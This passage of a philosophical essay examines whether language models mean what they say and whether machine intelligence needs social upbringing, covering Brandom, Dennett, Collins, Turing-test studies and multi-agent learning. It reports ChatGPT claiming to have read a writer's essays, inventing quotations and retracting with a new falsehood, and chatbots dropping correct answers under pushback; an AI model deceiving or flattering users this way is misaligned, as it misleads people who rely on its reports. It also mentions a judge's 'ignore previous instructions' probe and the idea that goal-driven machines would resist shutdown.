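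They have another argument that doesn't depend on this detail. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had used a language with the same grammar and all the same statistical patterns as English, but wildly different meanings. Training would have produced exactly the same model. This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks training detects what words mean. It is less effective against inherited reference, because two identical models could mean different things if their surroundings differed, like the two women in Putnam's Twin Earth example.

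Stone and Stojnić deny the first premise. In one of their examples, a doctor means to remind a child about a test at four o'clock but accidentally sends the message to a nurse, who carries out a test on a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor never meant to give any. They also note that someone who intends to say "racket" but says "bat" by a slip of the tongue has still said "bat". These examples show that words can mean something their speaker didn't intend, but not that words can have a meaning when nobody intended anything, since the doctor was using English to tell somebody something.

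Stone and Stojnić's conclusion depends on their theory of words. They hold that a speaker has used a particular word if the process that produced the utterance selected an item whose causal history runs back through other speakers to whoever coined the word. A model can meet this condition if training gives it such items, whether or not it has a mind. They call meaning "a low bar" and leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. They seem right to separate that question from whether the sentences have meaning, since a reply that Madrid is the capital of Spain can be true even if nobody has asserted it.

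### Being held to what was said

Brandom's theory requires more than an inferential theory that considers only how words connect with each other, because on his view making a claim means taking on a responsibility to other people. On the simpler theory, "and" means what it does because people infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and a model that follows the same pattern means the same thing by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the pattern too, if current flows only when two switches are both on, and the circuit doesn't mean anything. A follower of Brandom can agree, and add that this is because no one could hold the circuit to a claim.

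Holding someone to a claim or promise ordinarily requires that the speaker still exist later and be able to recall it or consult a record. The speaker must also be able to face consequences for being wrong, and to answer a challenge by giving a reason or taking back what was said. With a chatbot, three different things could count as the speaker.

| Condition | The trained model | The conversation | The company |
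|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Lasts until the company retires it, but holds many conversations at once | Lasts as long as the user continues it | Lasts even when it replaces the model |
| Memory | Usually keeps nothing from a conversation in its parameters | Has the text so far, up to a limit, and any notes the company has saved | Can store every conversation |
| Liability to sanction | Only through retraining, which affects later versions | The user can stop trusting it or end it | Can lose customers, money and reputation |
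| Response to challenges | Only within a conversation | Can give reasons and retract | Can reply, but seldom does so about a single answer |

Memory matters less than it seems to, because a person who forgets a promise has still broken it. It is enough that someone can show whoever made the promise a record of it. Retraining is only a little like punishment. Stone and Stojnić point out that the ratings used in training combine the preferences of many hired raters, so the complaint of the user who was misled may have no effect.

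Chatbots do best at responding to challenges, but some of their success may be misleading. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 research that found chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users questioned them. Someone who withdraws a claim whenever anybody objects isn't tracking whether she was entitled to make it. Newer models may be better. Researchers can test this by challenging right and wrong answers equally often and counting how many of each a model withdraws.

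A promise also requires the ability to act later. A chatbot that offers to remind someone about a meeting on Friday can't keep that promise if no program will start it up that day. An AI agent with a calendar and permission to send messages could keep it, so developers can change whether a system meets this condition without changing the underlying model.

### A retraction

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT, which Stone and Stojnić examine in detail. She had asked it to help her choose which of her essays to mention to a literary agent. It offered to find the strongest ones and said it would read them as an editor would. She sent links, and it praised her writing extravagantly. When she later asked whether it was really reading the essays, it said it had read every word and quoted lines she had never written. After further objections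 it apologised and admitted that it hadn't been able to open one essay, but claimed that it could usually read those she had published on another site. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read those either, so the retraction contained a new falsehood.

Guinzburg could keep score on the conversation much as Sam kept score on Ruth when they were picking mushrooms. The praise was worth something only if it was based on reading the essays. Once she saw that the quotations were invented, she had no reason to rely on the praise, and the apology withdrew the claim that had supported it. In this limited sense the conversation was committed to what it had said. But it could not make up for a mistake. If she had already sent the agent a bad selection, it could only have apologized again.

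The trained model, however, hadn't retracted anything. While it was generating an apology to Guinzburg, it may have been generating messages to other writers that said it had read every word of their essays. A person who takes back a claim to one listener but keeps making it to everyone else hasn't really taken it back.

The company is the remaining candidate. Some philosophers hold that older programs, such as those that fill in a bank's letters, speak for the people who designed them. Stone and Stojnić argue that this doesn't easily apply to chatbots, because no designer decides what a reply should say. Presumably nobody at OpenAI had an opinion about Guinzburg's essays. But a shop can be bound by what its sales assistant tells a customer, even if the manager never thought about the matter. A company that offers a chatbot as an adviser invites people to rely on its advice, so it is reasonable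 to hold the company answerable for what the advice leads to, whatever its legal liability. Still, this doesn't mean the company made the claim. The conversation made the claim and withdrew it, but only the company could bear the consequences, whereas Ruth could do all three herself.

### Treating a chatbot as an agent

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains how the philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided the question of what a system really believes or means. An observer could in principle predict a housekeeping robot's movements from physics, or more easily from how its designers meant it to work. It may be easier still to treat the robot as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He thought that a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its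 behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact to discover.

Dennett's method predicts what Guinzburg's chatbot will say only if the user attributes the right beliefs and desires to it. Someone who assumed that it had read the essays and wanted to give honest advice would have predicted its replies badly. A better assumption was that it wanted to please Guinzburg and would agree with whatever she seemed to think. So on Dennett's view, a chatbot can have beliefs and desires and still not mean what it says.

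In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah objects that the stance can't explain why a system should keep behaving as predicted in situations nobody has observed. jbkjr replies that the model of the system's beliefs and desires should have to work in new situations too, but agrees that this requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. The stance also leaves out responsibility. A chess player may find it useful to suppose that a program wants her queen, but she can't infer from this what, if anything, the program owes her.

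Some Wittgensteinians who discuss AI alignment think Dennett's view counts too many things as agents. They hold that words like "want", "believe" and "intelligent" get their meaning from the lives of creatures that grow up, need food, protect their bodies and die. On this view, people who call a machine an agent misunderstand the word. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Wittgenstein himself compared "a machine thinks" to asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

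Critics answer that this argument tries to settle a question about the world by defining words. They also point out that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running. A Wittgensteinian could reply that having a reason to stay switched on is nothing like being hungry, but would then have to explain how much like an animal something must be before it can want anything. Collins made the same complaint about people who insist that a body is necessary. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. This is plausible when the concern is misplaced trust, since Guinzburg was misled whether or not anything meant to mislead her.

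### Which verdicts depend on the facts

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disagreements about models to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. This explains much of the dispute, but under some of the theories, whether models mean what they say also depends on what the models are like.

| Theory | Answer for present chatbots | What would change the answer |
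|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference | Their words refer, if training counts as joining a community | Evidence about whether they defer to other speakers, if joining requires it |
| Meaning from the speaker's intentions | Their words mean nothing | Finding internal states that stand for things and guide the choice of words |
| Davidson's triangle | A model trained only on text doesn't think about tables | A camera, and a partner who reacts to the same table and to the model |
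| Dretske's and Millikan's functions | It depends on what training selected their internal states to do | Evidence that those states have the function of tracking things outside the text |
| Brandom's scorekeeping | Users can keep score on a conversation, but it cannot bear all the responsibilities of a speaker | Lasting records, consistent retractions and something at stake |
| Dennett's intentional stance | They have whatever beliefs and desires predict their behaviour | Better or worse predictions |
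| Searle's intrinsic intentionality | Running a program isn't enough for thought | A machine with the causal powers of a brain |
| The Wittgensteinian view | They aren't agents | A life much more like an animal's |

The answer from functions is especially uncertain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also doubts that an inherited link to the world is enough without functions that involve the world. But predicting tokens is only the first stage of training. If an internal state survives later training on code because it helps the model find real errors, its function might be to indicate errors. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have such states.

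Other answers depend little on experiments. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, hold that giving reasons requires conscious subjects who recognise each other as such, and that even a program that modelled human minds perfectly would only simulate giving reasons. On their view, a better retraction from ChatGPT would have made no difference. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, reach the opposite conclusion. They define meaning as a relation in which one experience picks out another, and treat the tokens a model processes as its experiences. By that definition, a model means something whenever one token leads it to another, and the octopus would have meant something too.

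## Whether learning from text can replace growing up in a society

If human-like intelligence requires a social upbringing, a machine without one should fail at something, and people who hold this view should be able to say what. Some of them made such predictions before language models existed. Most of the predictions were about conversation, and researchers have since tested some of them.

### Turing's child machine

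Alan Turing, who proposed the conversation test in 1950, thought that one way to make a thinking machine was to build a simple one and educate it. Proudfoot's *Child machines* collects his remarks on this plan. Turing supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little writing and lots of blank sheets. He joked that other pupils would make fun of the machine at school, so it would need a private teacher. He said that an education would "in practice" be essential for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time, which leaves open the possibility of making one another way.

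Turing tried to teach a simple machine with two signals. A "pain" signal cancelled a tentative instruction and a "pleasure" signal made it permanent. He found the results disappointing because the machine learned so slowly. He also recognised that rewards and punishments are not enough to educate a child, and that the teacher needs some other way to tell the pupil things. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

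Developers of language models ended up with a similar mixture. A model gets most of its knowledge by predicting text, and ratings of its answers then work rather like Turing's two signals. Turing misjudged which subjects would be hard, however. He expected a machine without hands or feet to do well at chess and codebreaking but to struggle with languages, which he thought depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". He also cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in infancy, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. In its first stage of training, a language model receives text but can't ask questions, so communication runs in only one direction.

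### Training inside a society

Bruce Edmonds, who studies social systems with computer models, made a stronger claim than Turing. Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, held that a machine could pass the Turing test over an extended period only if its makers embedded it in society. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, argue for this roughly as follows:

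1. Holding a conversation requires a huge body of knowledge that people in a culture share.
2. No designer can put all of this into a machine in advance, so the machine has to acquire it through a long period of learning within a human society.
3. The conversation itself adds to what the speakers share, so the machine must also go on learning during the test.
4. Therefore a machine that works only from what its designers put into it will not pass.

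Edmonds and Gershenson add a mathematical argument that learning differs from computation. Suppose we number all possible programs $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and, for each $n$, want a table of which of them eventually stop:

$$H_n(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_i \text{ eventually stops on input } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad i, j \le n$$

A correct table exists for every $n$, but no program can take any $n$ it is given, produce the correct table and stop, because that would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A learner can instead start with a table of zeros, run each program for longer and longer, and change a program's entry to 1 when it stops. The table will eventually be right, although nobody may be able to tell when.

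The learner is itself a program that an ordinary computer can run, so the proof only shows a difference between giving a final answer and revising an answer for ever. The proof also has nothing to do with other people.

Their comparison with memory loss is more persuasive. They accept that someone could "compile" the results of cultural learning into a fixed program, and that this program might pass a short test. In a longer test, it would resemble a person who can no longer form new memories, who seems normal at first but soon loses track of the conversation. A language model with fixed parameters is much like the compiled program, except that it can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation. The comparison therefore applies much better to months of acquaintance than to an afternoon's conversation.

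Edmonds and Gershenson were right that nobody would design the necessary knowledge into a machine by hand. But their argument doesn't consider that a machine could learn it from an enormous amount of text, rather than by living among people.

### What Collins thinks a machine lacks

Harry Collins predicted in 2008 that no machine without a place in lived social life would pass a well-designed Turing test. His prediction comes from a theory about what people learn from one another. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) defines socialness as "the capacity to attain social fluency in one or more cultures". People with this capacity can acquire collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group, is never fully written down, and can be learned only by living in the group.

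Such knowledge matters most for actions that people must perform differently in different situations. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, and a machine could copy it. But a man who greeted his daughter, his bank manager and a grieving widow in the same way would seem to be joking, hostile or mad. Collins thought older AI programs failed because programmers had tried to replace this understanding with rules, and no set of rules covers every occasion when people may properly break them.

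Language models led him to revise the criticism. He now says they are going through something "much closer to human socialisation", because they learn from the language itself and can keep up as a society changes. He could hardly deny this, having long argued that immersion in a group's talk can teach someone to speak as its members do without practising their skills.

Collins thinks language models still lack primary socialisation, the stage in which a small child learns her native language and her society's moral code from her family. School and specialist training come later and build on it. A language model learns from the internet first, and developers try to correct its behaviour afterwards. He thinks this is why ChatGPT had no moral compass. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions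 of other authors' titles. He concluded that it did not know what truth was.

A simpler explanation for the invented books is that a network trained to continue text produces likely titles when it has no record of the real ones. Later training makes invention more common if raters prefer a confident list to an admission of ignorance. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce the problem by rewarding such admissions, without giving the model anything like a family.

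It's also unclear why the order of learning should matter so much. Children learn from their families before they learn from books because toddlers can't read, but this doesn't show that moral understanding would fail to develop if it came after book learning. Collins allows that models might one day get the equivalent of primary socialisation, once they understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

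### When judges choose the machine

In a three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will choose the machine about half the time. In earlier tests of this kind, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported very different results. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) includes those results and an additional experiment.

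The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each played eight five-minute games, four as the judge and four as the human whom a judge had to identify. All the language models received instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and some details of the study. In some games they were also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, was included to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. The table shows the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

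| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges choosing between a human and GPT-4.5 with the persona correctly identified the human 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

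The difference the persona made gives Collins's view some support. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The researchers supplied some of that social knowledge when they wrote the persona, which they chose after trying five prompts and seven models. But a few lines of instructions can hardly replace a childhood. They specified a part for the models to play but did not teach them to use language.

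The more serious problem is that most judges didn't ask difficult questions. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, which people often write about. The most accurate judges typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. When judges explained their decisions, they mentioned style and conversational flow far more often than knowledge or reasoning.

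### Longer and harder tests

Edmonds's claim was about extended tests and Collins's was about well-designed ones, so five minutes of small talk refutes neither. Jones and Bergen also ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new online participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Online participants had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but they still did no better than chance.

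*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could recognise a human group discussion without questioning anyone. They succeeded 61% of the time, and the discussion's length made no significant difference overall.

Having something in common with the human witness may help more than extra time. The undergraduates, whose human witnesses were students at the same university, did better than the online participants against every machine in the table. Collins would expect this. He distinguishes a mere set of people, such as those who wear shoelaces, from a group with tacit knowledge of its own, such as midwives, who are harder to impersonate because a real midwife can ask questions that test that knowledge. However, the undergraduates did better with almost every kind of question, so they may just have been better judges. Even they chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human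 69% of the time. A fairer test of Collins's prediction would use judges and human witnesses from the same close-knit profession and give them hours to talk.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, investigated whether machine text has become the same as human text or still differs in ways that judges overlook. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. A simple statistical classifier used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors to tell their answers apart, and was right about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

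Human judges did better than chance but missed much of this information. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.77 at finding GPT-5's answer and only 0.27 at finding the human's. As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. This suggests that a pass can reflect the judge's limitations as well as the machine's ability, though the test used written answers rather than live chats.

However, the classifier's success doesn't show that GPT-5 misunderstood the stories. The clues included dense punctuation, repetition and a lack of typing errors, and a machine could write this way and still understand the stories. Whether a machine can be detected therefore doesn't show whether it has social understanding.

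A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a much harder test. Kurzweil explains in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) that he expects a machine to pass by 2029 and Kapor does not. Under the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each of three judges will interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have given the machine an 85% chance of passing before 2030, in answer to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). This suggests that these forecasters don't expect two hours of questioning to be enough to expose a machine, though it isn't evidence about what a machine can do.

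If learning from text gives language models a place in social life, Collins's prediction survives the results, but it no longer shows that a machine has to grow up among people. Collins denies that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation, so the results count against his prediction for ordinary conversation, though severe tests might still prove him right.

### Why physicists ignored a paper

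Ordinary conversation may be a poor place to look for collective tacit knowledge, because people write so much of it down. Collins and the computer scientist Thorne therefore turn to new scientific work, which people have written little about.

Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One praised it as professionally done, but they all chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, which seemed to cite each other a great deal, and the style seemed wrong to them. They also thought the time for such attacks on relativity had passed. Collins adds that their training had already directed their attention elsewhere.

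They weren't just applying a rule against unknown authors. One mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". Physicists had also given serious attention to improbable claims by Joe Weber, an established researcher, about the sensitivity of his own detectors. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking in small groups of experts, which language models don't take part in.

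The other example is an early type of laser. People who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful team copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the electrode. Their lasers could work even if they didn't know that the wire's length mattered.

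The laser is a good example of knowledge that was missing from the written record at the time. The fringe paper is a less convincing example, because a program could look up the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much. That's true, but people can't say exactly how they recognise faces either, and neural networks learn to recognise them from examples. Collins and Thorne don't report what would be the best evidence, a test of whether models set aside the same papers as physicists do, including cases where an unknown author turned out to be right.

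They also allow that a model could one day join the physicists' discussions and learn as Collins did during 45 years among them. Like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They worry that developers might instead let models learn from everybody's conversations, without the boundaries that keep cranks out of expert groups. This makes the obstacle mostly a matter of access, and it doesn't show that a machine with access would be unable to learn.

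### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's main experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box contains a car, and each of the others contains a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to swap the contestant's box for the remaining one. She should accept, because her first box has a one-in-three chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a two-in-three chance.

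In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still gave the usual advice to switch doors. Later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suspect that people had discussed Fraser's example online, or that developers had added a correction.

In April 2025 they tried a version that nobody had discussed. Survivors of an apocalypse play the game, a contestant chooses box A, and the host shows that box C contains a goat. The contestant must decide whether to switch to box B. Someone who needs milk more than transport will prefer a goat to a car. Box A has a two in three chance of containing a goat and box B only one in three, so she should keep A, or take the goat in C if the rules allow it.

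All 20 language models recommended box B. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. Collins and Thorne also used ten of the 14 answers they received from people. All ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, although some got the probabilities wrong.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne rejected two human answers because they gave no explanation and two because the respondents had got stuck on the original puzzle. Of all 14 people, ten (71%) raised the point about the goat. Collins and Thorne had also just explained the original problem and its solution to these people, so anyone hearing the same question with an apocalypse added would suspect that the apocalypse mattered. The models received only the question. The 20 models also weren't independent cases, since six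 came from OpenAI and four from Google.

It's also doubtful that the models failed because they lacked a social upbringing. None of the human respondents had grown up after an apocalypse, yet they reasoned that petrol would run short and a goat would still give milk. People have written about both facts at length, and a model would probably have chosen the goat if asked directly which was more useful to survivors. The models failed to apply this knowledge to a puzzle that looked familiar.

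Collins and Thorne describe a similar failure, "overshadowing", in which the standard discussion of a question is so common that a model answers as if the question hadn't been changed. For example, given a prompt in which someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, GPT-4o gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive the next day. They admit that the apocalypse results might be another case of this. People make such mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. A normal upbringing evidently doesn't prevent overshadowing, even if people are less prone to it.

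### Whether models improve only because people write more

Collins and Thorne conclude from these examples that language models seem to get cleverer because human writing changes. On their account, people work out the answer to a new problem by talking about it, and models can learn the answer once people have written it down. A model's success on a puzzle people have already written about would then be no evidence that it can solve a new one.

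Collins and Thorne's most cautious claim is that some apparent improvements in models come from humans getting cleverer, and they accept that better designs and training methods can help too. That is very plausible. But they also say that models seem to get cleverer *only* because humans do, and their own paper contains evidence against this. After ChatGPT had learned to handle the glass doors, Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although people had presumably not discussed this version on the internet. Collins and Thorne say that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle".

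They predict that models will solve the apocalypse problem within a year or two of its publication. That result wouldn't settle the dispute, because someone who thinks models are learning to reason better would predict it too. A better test would use unpublished puzzles. Researchers could write fifty variations on well-known problems, half with a change that affects the answer and half with an irrelevant one, such as a new hat for the host. They could then test older and newer models on a system that keeps no record for later training. If the newer models did better, discussion of those puzzles couldn't be the reason. The irrelevant changes would expose a model that had merely learned to treat every puzzle as altered.

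Collins notes in his 2024 paper that a deep learning program can become better at chess than any human in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself. Language models can contribute to discoveries in a similar way if a program checks their attempts. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write short programs, scored the results automatically, and gave the best programs back to the model to improve. One problem was to find as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid without any three of them lying on a line. Mathematicians had found at most 496. FunSearch found 512, a solution that wasn't in the human writing the model had learned from.

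Collins and Thorne can account for cases like this because they accept that machines can contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which experts agree so completely on methods and assumptions that research consists of solving set puzzles. Searching for points in a grid fits this description well. But they also say that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If a machine's success is enough to put a field in that category, no success could count against their theory. They would need to classify fields in advance, perhaps by how often expert referees disagree, and then predict where machines will fail.

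The corrected claim is narrower. Machines can go beyond the written record where something other than a community's judgement shows whether an answer is right, such as the rules of chess or a program that checks a proof. They should have more trouble where experts are still arguing about what would count as a good answer. This fits the physicists' treatment of the fringe paper, as well as much of law and politics. It doesn't make a childhood necessary, because a newcomer could learn what experts currently accept by taking part in their arguments as an adult, as Collins did.

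### Models as a cultural technology

In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in the journal *Science* that large models should be seen mainly as a cultural and social technology rather than as intelligent agents. Like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, the models let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, the question of whether a model has had a proper upbringing may not apply, because a model is more like a library than a person. Farrell and his colleagues agree with Collins that much of what looks like a machine's intelligence comes from the people whose words it learned from.

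This explains why a model can know so much about being in love or feeling the wind on your face. But being a cultural technology doesn't rule out being an agent. A schoolteacher also passes on what other people discovered, and she still makes decisions and learns from her mistakes. The comparison with a library suits a model that has only learned to predict text, but it fits less well once developers have trained the model on the results of its own attempts and given it tools to act with. Unlike a book on plumbing, which leaves the reader to mend the pipe, an AI agent that has read about a software fault may go on to repair it.

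The view that human-like intelligence needs a society is strongest in explaining where new knowledge comes from. If a model learned midwifery only from midwives' writing, its knowledge will become outdated when their practice changes, unless they write about the change or someone lets the model take part in their discussions. A model can therefore keep depending on society even if it never needed an upbringing.

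## Whether an artificial agent needs other agents to keep improving

Some researchers think that a machine needs other agents to keep improving, not just to stay up to date. If they are right, an AGI working alone would eventually stop improving, however capable it was at the start.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. Its starting point is that a learner can learn only what its data contain. For example, an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead physicists to quantum theory, could not have predicted the result.

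A program can also produce its own data. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. But in a small world that never changes, it soon settles on the few actions that bring reward and gets no new data. A language model can write its own training text, but rare content tends to disappear when models are trained this way. Suppose one sentence in a thousand about garden birds mentions waxwings. A model trained on those sentences may mention waxwings a little less often, a second model trained on the first one's output less often still, and after several rounds waxwings no longer appear in the output.

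The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner stops improving when its data no longer contain anything new to it.
2. Fixed data run out, and a learner alone in an unchanging world stops producing new data.
3. Other agents that are also learning keep changing the world, and so keep producing new data.
4. Therefore a learner among other learners can go on improving where a solitary one would stop.

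This shows that other agents are one source of new data, but not that they are the only one. The new data in the double-slit experiment came from light, and a physicist living alone could have collected them with a lamp and a card. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention other sources too, such as an environment that adapts to the learner or a reward for curiosity. They object that, even with a reward for curiosity, somebody still has to decide where the learner should explore, and exploring takes time away from improving at what it already does. Rivals remove this choice, because a rival's latest success is the next problem to solve. The researchers call the result compounding innovation, in which each innovation creates an opening for another.

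### Rivals, acquaintances and institutions

They think three kinds of social structure contribute to this. The loosest is collective living, in which individuals affect one another just by being nearby. If every bird on an island eats the same seeds, a bird that can crack a harder nut has that food to itself. One algorithm imitates this by letting a group of agents grow when it earns more reward, until crowding makes some agents abandon a habit they would otherwise have kept.

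Collective living also produces arms races, as when cheetahs and gazelles each evolve to run faster in response to the other. Because rivals improve together, each usually meets opponents of about its own ability. By contrast, a chess beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and never find out which of her moves were better than others.

But crowding works through competition, so agents may never reach an outcome that requires cooperation. Arms races can also cycle through the same strategies without producing improvement. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of strategies tends to narrow at high skill levels to a few that beat one another in turn, as in rock-paper-scissors.

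In social relationships, individuals recognise one another and remember how others have behaved. An ape that shares food can refuse a known cheat next time, which rewards subtler cheating and starts the escalation described in the Machiavellian account of primate brains. Relationships also make it easier to learn from successful companions. But copying adds nothing new, and where inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers do better than inventors until little worth copying is left.

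The remaining structure is a higher-level unit, which forms when smaller units combine, as cells did in the first animals. Such a unit can change the choices its members face. Suppose all the herders on a common would gain if everyone kept fewer goats, but any herder who cut down alone would lose. A village council can offer them a single choice between everyone cutting down and nobody doing so, which gives each herder a reason to agree. The drawback of higher-level units is that simple members are easier to control, and evolution often simplifies them, as it did with the reduced brains of specialised castes in social insects. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues rely on human culture as the exception. People move between overlapping groups, and language lets a group store more information than any one brain could.

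They admit that current multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", and that each mechanism on its own has brought only partial success. They propose that a system combining all of them would be more likely to succeed. They may be right, but their only example of the combination working is human history.

### Playing against a copy

The oldest evidence that opponents can replace a teacher comes from self-play. TD-Gammon learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go the same way, starting from random moves and using no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

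Two years later Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and the agents developed strategies that nobody had programmed. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Next the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to the barricade, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

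An opponent in self-play is another agent only in a limited sense. AlphaGo Zero and its copy had no shared language or lasting relationship, and neither could object that the other had played unfairly. Playing against the copy gave AlphaGo Zero problems of the right difficulty. Hide-and-seek was a little closer to social life because teammates had to work together, but its designers had fixed what counted as winning. In both cases, the rules determined whether each attempt succeeded, so the agents did not need a community to judge them.

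A program that plays only copies of its current self can forget how to beat strategies it no longer uses. DeepMind's engineers therefore built variety into the opponents of AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained against several pools of opponents, each of which made it cope with particular strategies.

### Voices inside one model

If other agents help mainly by disagreeing, a single model might be able to disagree with itself. Developers train reasoning models, a kind of language model, to write out their working before they reply, largely by rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that this working resembles a conversation between people with different perspectives, and that training reinforces this pattern because it improves the answers. The researchers used a language model to identify distinct voices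 in the working of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They report that these voices were much more diverse in personality and expertise than those in models without this training.

Vygotsky thought that children's reasoning begins as conversation and later becomes internal. Conversational reasoning in a language model could be a machine counterpart. But a model asked to identify the speakers in such reasoning may find two simply because the text contains the word "but". A more convincing test would be to rewrite the reasoning without its conversational style, keeping every step, and see whether the model still reached the right answers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) does not count self-reflection as collaboration, because it involves only one decision-maker.

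Even if the proposal is right, it is evidence against ongoing dependence on other agents, since a model that can produce both sides of an argument doesn't need a partner for that. It presumably learned to do this from people's arguments, so its dependence on them would be in the past. However, all the voices draw on the same parameters and input, so although one can correct another's division by zero, none can supply an experimental result that is absent from both.

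### Teams against single agents

Separate agents can try different things and tell one another what happened. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps when the amount of computation is the same. Copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked on twelve long tasks, each with a program that could score any attempt. Every agent had 12 hours. A hundred agents worked separately, in ten teams of ten, or, on four of the tasks, as one large team. Teammates could post notes on a shared forum, and no agent was in charge. Each arrangement was judged by its best result.

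Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The table shows some of the results, including the two tasks on which the teams lost. Scores on different tasks use different scales.

| Task | One agent, average score | One team of ten, average score | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising a mathematical proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | +187.7% |
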